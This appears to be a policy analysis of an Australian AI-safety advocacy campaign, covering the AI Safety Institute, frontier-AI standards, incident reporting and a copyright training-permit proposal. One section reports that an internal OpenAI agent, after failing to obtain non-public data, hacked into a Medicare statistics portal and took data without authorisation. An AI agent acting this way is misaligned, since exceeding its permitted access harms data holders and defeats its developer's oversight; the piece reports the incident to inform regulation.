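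Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and said it would start work early in 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The institute is the campaign's clearest success, though a modest one. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year after that. Both annual amounts are slightly below the $8–50 million a year that Good Ancestors had asked for. The institute is part of the industry department, whereas the campaign had wanted an independent body. Its job includes testing advanced models, but the Australian Government stated in April 2026 that the institute "will not be a regulator".

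On 15 July 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up an Office of AI to design new AI standards and put them into law. The department's *Office of AI* mentions energy and water rules for large data centres, and copyright protection for Australian creators. Labor's outline of the standards also included safety, but listed it after energy and water.

A week later ministers published a separate list of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent. The list covered a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, safety at work, risks to consumers such as surveillance pricing, and automated decisions by government. Critics concerned with present harms could be fairly pleased, but nothing on the list specifically addressed loss of control or biological weapons.

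By then, an internal OpenAI agent had already hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not yet know about the breach, which would change the discussion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

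This was an agent doing something nobody had authorised, one of the five threats in the stress test. The damage seems to have been far below the test's threshold for moderate harm, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. But OpenAI was using the agent internally, so it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not have covered it, which lends some support to PauseAI's focus on development.

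A reporting law could have shortened part of the delay. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A duty to report quickly would have removed most of the 29 days. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its own agents to shorten the first 54 days, and the government was responsible for the last nine.

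Parliament now had a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before it in October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and described new internal controls on agents.

On 10 November Albanese announced that the standards would require "frontier" companies, meaning those with the most advanced models, to let outsiders evaluate their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A new regulator would enforce the rules with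 financial penalties, which the government has not yet specified. The institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model it developed. That would be tougher than the AI Act Good Ancestors had proposed, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits the government to very little. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) shows that the review also used "consider" for mandatory incident reporting. Albanese committed more firmly to reporting when he described the standards.

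In early December 2026 the campaign's four main requests stood as follows:

| Request | Outcome so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Set up inside the industry department, with about $7.5 million a year | Independence, and funding in the range requested |
| AI Act | Standards and a regulator for frontier companies promised, with legislation due in 2027 | A bill, and duties on businesses that use high-risk AI |
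| Incident reporting | Promised as part of the same standards | Deadlines, a full definition of an incident, and legal force |
| Gene synthesis screening | A government working group on synthetic biology and AI | A screening condition on import permits |

The plan still partly reflects Charlton's argument against a central authority. The planned regulator would oversee developers of frontier models, while the medicines and privacy regulators would presumably keep their own fields. The plan would fill the gap the stress test identified, but it leaves out much of the wider law on high-risk AI that the campaign's 2025 letter called for.

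### What the released emails show about the institute

Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources show that Good Ancestors had good access to Charlton's office. It met his staff in July 2025 and sent them the stress test in August, and his staff put it in touch with the department. In November Charlton came to an event in Parliament House where Good Ancestors and CivAI, an American group, demonstrated how people could misuse AI. According to Good Ancestors, he said he was keen to involve it further while the government developed the National AI Plan.

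On 20 November Good Ancestors met one of his advisers and afterwards sent a proposal for an AI safety institute, which it had written with another organisation, Gradient, about a year earlier. At 8:27 am on 24 November the adviser asked for a chat. At 11:15 Good Ancestors emailed a supportive quote, "as discussed", describing a world-leading institute as one of the best ways to keep Australians safe. The reply, "Fantastic, thanks heaps!", came four minutes later. Ministers announced the institute the next day.

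The decision had almost certainly been made by then, because governments need time to design and fund an institute. The quote shows that Charlton's office valued the campaign's approval, but not that it acted on the campaign's advice. The emails also include only what Good Ancestors told the office, and not what business groups, unions or other departments told it, so they make Good Ancestors look more central than it may have been.

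Australia's promise in Seoul is an obvious alternative explanation for the institute, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources linked the institute to international AI safety agreements. But ministers took 18 months to act on that promise, so it was not enough alone. The Business Council and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also asked for an institute. By late 2025 the government had its own reason to create one. It had chosen to rely on existing regulators and needed somebody to give them technical advice, and an institute was much cheaper and less contentious than an Act. The campaign may have won its request for an institute partly because the government was refusing its request for an Act.

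Good Ancestors probably had more to offer on the details. In December 2025 it told Charlton's office that it had almost 150 responses from AI safety specialists, including people at leading AI companies and foreign safety institutes, about what would attract them to an Australian institute or put them off. It pointed out that such people do not usually browse public service job advertisements. The adviser thanked Good Ancestors and noted that the group was already in touch with the department. Whether the institute changed its hiring or research as a result is unknown, but officials would have struggled to collect this information themselves. Staffing was still a worry a year later, when the head of the Australian Computer Society asked of the November announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?"

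### The synthetic DNA request

The clearest test of influence is a single line in the National AI Plan. In a brief sent to Charlton's adviser after the meeting on 20 November, Good Ancestors suggested that the plan announce mandatory safety screening of all synthetic DNA imported into Australia, calling this "very achievable and free". An hour later the adviser wrote that they had "followed up with the Department re synthetic DNA". The plan, published on 2 December, mentioned synthetic DNA. In February 2026 Good Ancestors told Charlton's office it was "excited that this made it into the plan".

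The plan does not include the requested screening rule, so the sequence is weaker evidence of successful lobbying than it first appears. The plan mentions only that the Department of Home Affairs is coordinating a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI. In its email of 20 November, Good Ancestors said it understood that Home Affairs had already convened a working group on the issue. The line also appears in a list of Home Affairs' other work on AI security, so the department could easily have supplied it without prompting.

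The emails show at most that Good Ancestors may have helped to get an existing group mentioned. It might also have contributed to the group's creation, but other causes are at least as likely. For example, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for screening of synthetic DNA orders, as Good Ancestors pointed out to Charlton's office at the time.

The mention still gave the campaign an official commitment to quote, and Good Ancestors cited it in February when asking again for mandatory screening. There is no public sign so far that the agriculture department has added the screening condition.

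### Why binding rules came in 2026

Albanese committed to legislation in July 2026, before the public or his own office knew about the Medicare breach and before the AI companies' warnings in September, so neither can explain the decision to legislate. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, also treats the breach as strengthening a push that was already under way.

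The breach seems to have changed what the legislation will contain. In July the emphasis was on data centres and copyright. In late September The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the new laws might include mandatory breach reporting, and by November Albanese was promising it, along with a regulator and outside evaluation. The companies' warnings probably made this easier politically, since it is hard to call safety rules hostile to an industry whose own leaders are asking for caution. But the companies were warning the whole world, while the rapid review and the demand for faster notification responded directly to the breach in Australia.

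On 17 November 2025, Good Ancestors asked Charlton's office for incident reporting, after Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. Good Ancestors complained that such disclosures were voluntary and that only one company had made this one. The National AI Plan, published two weeks later, did not include the measure. Albanese promised incident reporting a year after the request, once a government website had been hacked. Officials may have drawn on Good Ancestors' earlier work when they needed a policy quickly, but no released document shows that they did. The government has not published the full report of its rapid review.

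## The dispute over Good Ancestors' copyright proposal

In 2026 Good Ancestors also proposed legal permission to train AI models in Australia, which AI companies wanted. Developers train models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The Productivity Commission had suggested a text-and-data-mining exception, which would let them do this without asking the owners. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out in October 2025 in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, objecting that developers could then use creators' work "for free and without permission". She consulted on licensing instead. Milicevic and Giles explain in *Copyright and AI* (2025) that the options included a licence written into the Copyright Act, a scheme run by collecting societies (which gather fees for many owners at once) and voluntary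 deals.

Her decision affected what kind of data centres Australia would get. Companies can run existing AI models in Australia under current law, but they told the government that copyright was the "main barrier" to training new ones there, according to The Next Web's *Australia's AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag*.

### The training scheme

In March 2026, Good Ancestors wrote a two-page brief for politicians and journalists about a visit by Anthropic. It described the brief to Charlton's office in emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has released. A deal could benefit both investors and creators, it wrote, but "would require movement on a copyright training exemption". It called this "a slightly uncomfortable landing" because it usually wants more regulation of AI companies. In this case, it thought the companies had "the stronger arguments overall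 if the key risks are mitigated".

By mid-May it had a draft paper, and Sadler published the idea in June in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026). The scheme would work like this:

1. A company that wants to train models in Australia gets a permit and pays a tiered fee into the government's general revenue.
2. The company respects an opt-out, which lets Australian rights holders keep their works out of training.
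3. It meets the government's expectations for data centres, including commitments on energy and water, and any other conditions in the national interest.
4. In return, copyright no longer restricts its training, and the government helps it get electricity for new data centres sooner.
5. Separately, the government pays creators from general revenue through a public fund.

The fund is modelled on the Public Lending Right Act 1985, under which Australia compensates authors and publishers for sales they lose when libraries lend their books. Good Ancestors would extend the idea to other creators, but leaves the amount and the rules open.

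Good Ancestors wanted to keep the permit and the fund apart so that the government could change one without reopening the other, and so that the fund would not look like a disguised licensing scheme. Sadler added that Britain had got stuck trying to combine the technical question of what is in a dataset with the question of who gets paid. A separate fund could pay a songwriter without proof that a model had been trained on her songs.

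Good Ancestors also told officials that the separation would help solve "constitutional law issues", though it did not name them in its emails. One likely candidate is the rule that the federal government may acquire property only on just terms. The constitutional scholar Anne Twomey has warned that, depending on the drafting, letting AI companies scrape protected works could count as such an acquisition, as Bledsoe reports in *WTF now?! #59* (2026). If that is the problem, keeping the fund separate might make it worse, because an owner entitled to just terms would expect payment for the use of her own work, and Good Ancestors designed the fund so that it would not depend on use.

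### Why Good Ancestors thought licences would not be enough

Sadler's best argument is that a frontier model learns from material from all over the world, and no set of Australian licences covers it all. A company could sign every agreement on offer and still be sued by an owner it had never been able to find. He wrote that a model trained only on works that were easy to license would not be competitive.

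Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, had this answer for the companies: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." Negotiation may well work for music, which has organisations able to make such an offer, but it doesn't help with millions of web pages whose authors have no agent or collecting society. Sadler also wanted to preserve the deals that companies already make for paywalled material, so the permit would not let anyone bypass a paywall.

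Second, he argued that companies could go elsewhere, naming Japan, Canada and the United States, where early court rulings had favoured AI training as fair use. He said Australian creators would then get little or nothing and have no opt-out, and Australia would lose its bargaining position. He compared training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station, and argued that only the refinery gives a country a critical place in the supply chain.

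The American position is less settled than this suggests. Sadler noted that cases were continuing, and a group of publishers and creators' organisations told Albanese in October that American law does not allow unlimited use without negotiation. Companies also appear willing to invest in Australia without a change in the law. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), Anthropic agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, where observers expect it to run its models but not train them. Copyright law therefore seems to affect what companies do in Australia more than whether they invest there.

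OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until Australia resolves the copyright problem. Her statement supports Sadler's claim, but a company that was bluffing in a negotiation would say the same thing.

### The deal attributed to Anthropic

In late June, Pocock said a whistleblower had told him about an industry plan to offer investment in exchange for a copyright exemption. Under the plan, companies would put at least $50 billion into data centres and about $350 million a year into a fund for creators. He called it the "ultimate dirty deal". The government said his account was inaccurate, but within days the Australian Financial Review reported that Anthropic wanted a similar deal.

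Like the deal attributed to Anthropic, Good Ancestors' scheme combines permission to train, data centres and money for creators. Under that deal, companies would pay directly into a creators' fund, through what The Lawyer Mag's *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* describes as annual, subscription-type payments. Under Good Ancestors' scheme, they would pay the government, which would decide separately how much creators received and could attach conditions to the permit. No released email shows that Good Ancestors helped design the Anthropic offer or that Anthropic helped design the training scheme.

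### Consent, payment and investment

Most creators' groups were objecting to the companies' offer or the government's later proposals, but many of their objections also apply to Good Ancestors' scheme.

The main disagreement is about consent. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said at a rally at Parliament House on 1 July that anyone who wants to use a work needs permission (ArtistDirect, *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms*, 2026). An opt-out reverses that rule by treating silence as agreement. The October letter to Albanese, published by News/Media Alliance (2026), calls registries of opted-out works burdensome. It also calls robots.txt unworkable. This is a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone. Only a site's operator can edit it, so a novelist can't use it to protect her book on a site that has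 copied it.

Good Ancestors recognised part of this problem and revised its paper in May to explain that the opt-out had to be practical for both creators and companies. This is a sensible aim, but it leaves the difficult work of achieving it to whoever builds the system. In *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (2026), Morrow points out another gap, which is that much First Nations cultural knowledge is outside copyright. An opt-out for copyright holders would not protect it.

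Creators' groups have taken different positions on opt-outs. In 2024 the media workers' union asked for a right to opt out and for compulsory compensation, according to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026). NAVA, which represents visual artists, wants companies to use only works whose makers have opted in. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes a proposal by academics at the University of New South Wales that includes an opt-out, more transparency, fair pay and enforcement.

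The second objection is about money. Hayward said AI companies were offering "chump change", and the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, warned that government intervention would end the market for voluntary licences. Sadler thought his scheme would pay more, and to more people, than direct deals. He may be right, but he gave no figure for the fee or the fund, so nobody can check. The fund would also depend on each government's willingness to keep paying.

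A public fund could pay creators directly, which is an advantage because record labels and publishers often own the copyright in creators' work. The Copyright Agency's *PC TDM exception Q&A* asks for a similar compensation scheme, outside the Copyright Act, for Australians whose work companies have used for training overseas. But that scheme would cover training that Australian law cannot reach, whereas Good Ancestors would give creators a fund while also weakening their rights in Australia.

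Pocock and Ormston objected to the trade itself. Ormston saw a coordinated attempt by large companies to get governments to remove the companies' obligation to pay, "one country at a time". Sadler had warned that "the window is narrow". Ed Husic, by then a backbencher, agreed with Sadler that Australia had bargaining power but thought this was a reason to slow down.

### Is the permit an exception?

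Good Ancestors told officials and the media that its permit scheme was the opposite of a text-and-data-mining exception, because the permit would make companies pay for access to Australia while an exception would let them use copyrighted work for free.

For a novelist who does nothing, the permit would be very similar to an exception. Under either, a company could train on her book without asking or paying her, though under the permit she might receive something from the public fund.

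The difference is bigger for the company, which would have to pay a fee and meet conditions that an ordinary exception would not impose. A novelist who opts out would also notice a difference, although an exception can include an opt-out, as Europe's does. "The opposite" is therefore an exaggeration, and the permit is better described as a paid, conditional exception. Good Ancestors had itself written in a March email that a deal needed movement on an "exemption".

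In one respect the permit would be worse for copyright owners than a statutory licence. Under a statutory licence, owners cannot refuse the use of their work, but they are owed money for it. The permit fee would go to the government instead.

The opt-out also seems to be available only to Australian rights holders. If so, foreign authors could neither refuse nor expect money from a fund meant for Australians. Twomey warned that training on international material in Australia might give foreign owners grounds to sue there, and the Digital Creators Coalition thought the government's own options would breach Australia's treaties. Good Ancestors' scheme seems more open to the treaty objection than a scheme that treated foreign and Australian authors alike.

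### The government's position after July 2026

Charlton's office introduced Good Ancestors to Rowland's staff in May. By then, Good Ancestors had also joined the government's reference group on copyright and AI. The introduction mattered because ministers were divided. Ayres and Charlton were the keenest on AI investment, while Rowland and the arts minister, Tony Burke, wanted to protect creators.

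On 15 July Albanese seemed to side with creators. He said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He included control over the price, and called anything less theft. Annabelle Herd, head of the recording industry's association, told AI companies that "now is the time to get on with licensing", as Jenke reported in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (2026). Good Ancestors' scheme would not have met Albanese's standard, because artists could refuse to take part but not set a price.

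The government still wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia", a phrase quoted in Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. On 15 September Pocock tabled leaked consultation documents with two options. The first would let a company that had made deals with enough rights holders train on any unprotected Australian material. The second would let collecting societies license the work of a whole industry, including the work of non-members. Creators who wanted to stay out would have to protect their work digitally under either option. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on".

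Like Good Ancestors' scheme, these options include an opt-out, but rights holders would be paid through deals rather than a public fund. The resemblance is weak evidence that Good Ancestors influenced the options, since AI companies were also lobbying for easier access and Europe already had an opt-out.

The government had not published a draft law by early November. Later that month, a parliamentary inquiry supported finding a new way to compensate artists, and Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the music industry remained opposed. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the joint committee on AI also backed training advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies. The committee can only make recommendations, but its position is close to the bargain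 Good Ancestors had proposed.

Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. According to the article *Pocock* in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he opposed any change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of most rights holders, and dismissed the major parties' "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'".

### Would hosting training make AI safer?

A permit could help with safety by giving the government leverage over companies while they are still building a model, before any rule about public release applies. This stage matters because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. But the permit conditions described in Sadler's article and the emails' summaries cover energy, water and the national interest, not safety tests or incident reports, and without safety conditions the scheme is mainly an investment policy.

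Sadler's two main claims are also in tension. If companies can easily train in Japan or Canada, Australia cannot demand much before they leave. Its bargaining position would improve once a company had spent billions on a data centre it could not move, but the company would expect legal certainty in return for that investment and would resist new conditions. A government that depended on the investment might also become less willing to regulate.

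Helping companies get electricity faster also seems to conflict with the cap on AI capabilities that Good Ancestors eventually wants. The harm is small if the companies would otherwise train the same models elsewhere. But if Australian land and power let them train more or sooner, the scheme would speed up the development that Good Ancestors considers dangerous.

The proposal also has a political drawback. Pocock and the Greens supported the campaign's two main requests before the 2025 election, and both attacked the government's copyright options in 2026. In his dissent, Pocock called for both stricter AI safeguards and leaving copyright alone, so a politician can care about AI safety without accepting the trade.

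The creators' groups and Pocock criticised AI companies and ministers, not Good Ancestors or its funders. On 1 June, however, Good Ancestors told officials that it had answered an enquiry about the paper, apparently from a journalist, by pointing to its record of calling for more AI regulation. That record includes a November 2025 email about the Claude espionage case, which complained that Anthropic had shown "no contrition". Four months later Good Ancestors sided with AI companies on copyright while calling that position uncomfortable, which looks more like a judgement about one policy than loyalty to the industry.
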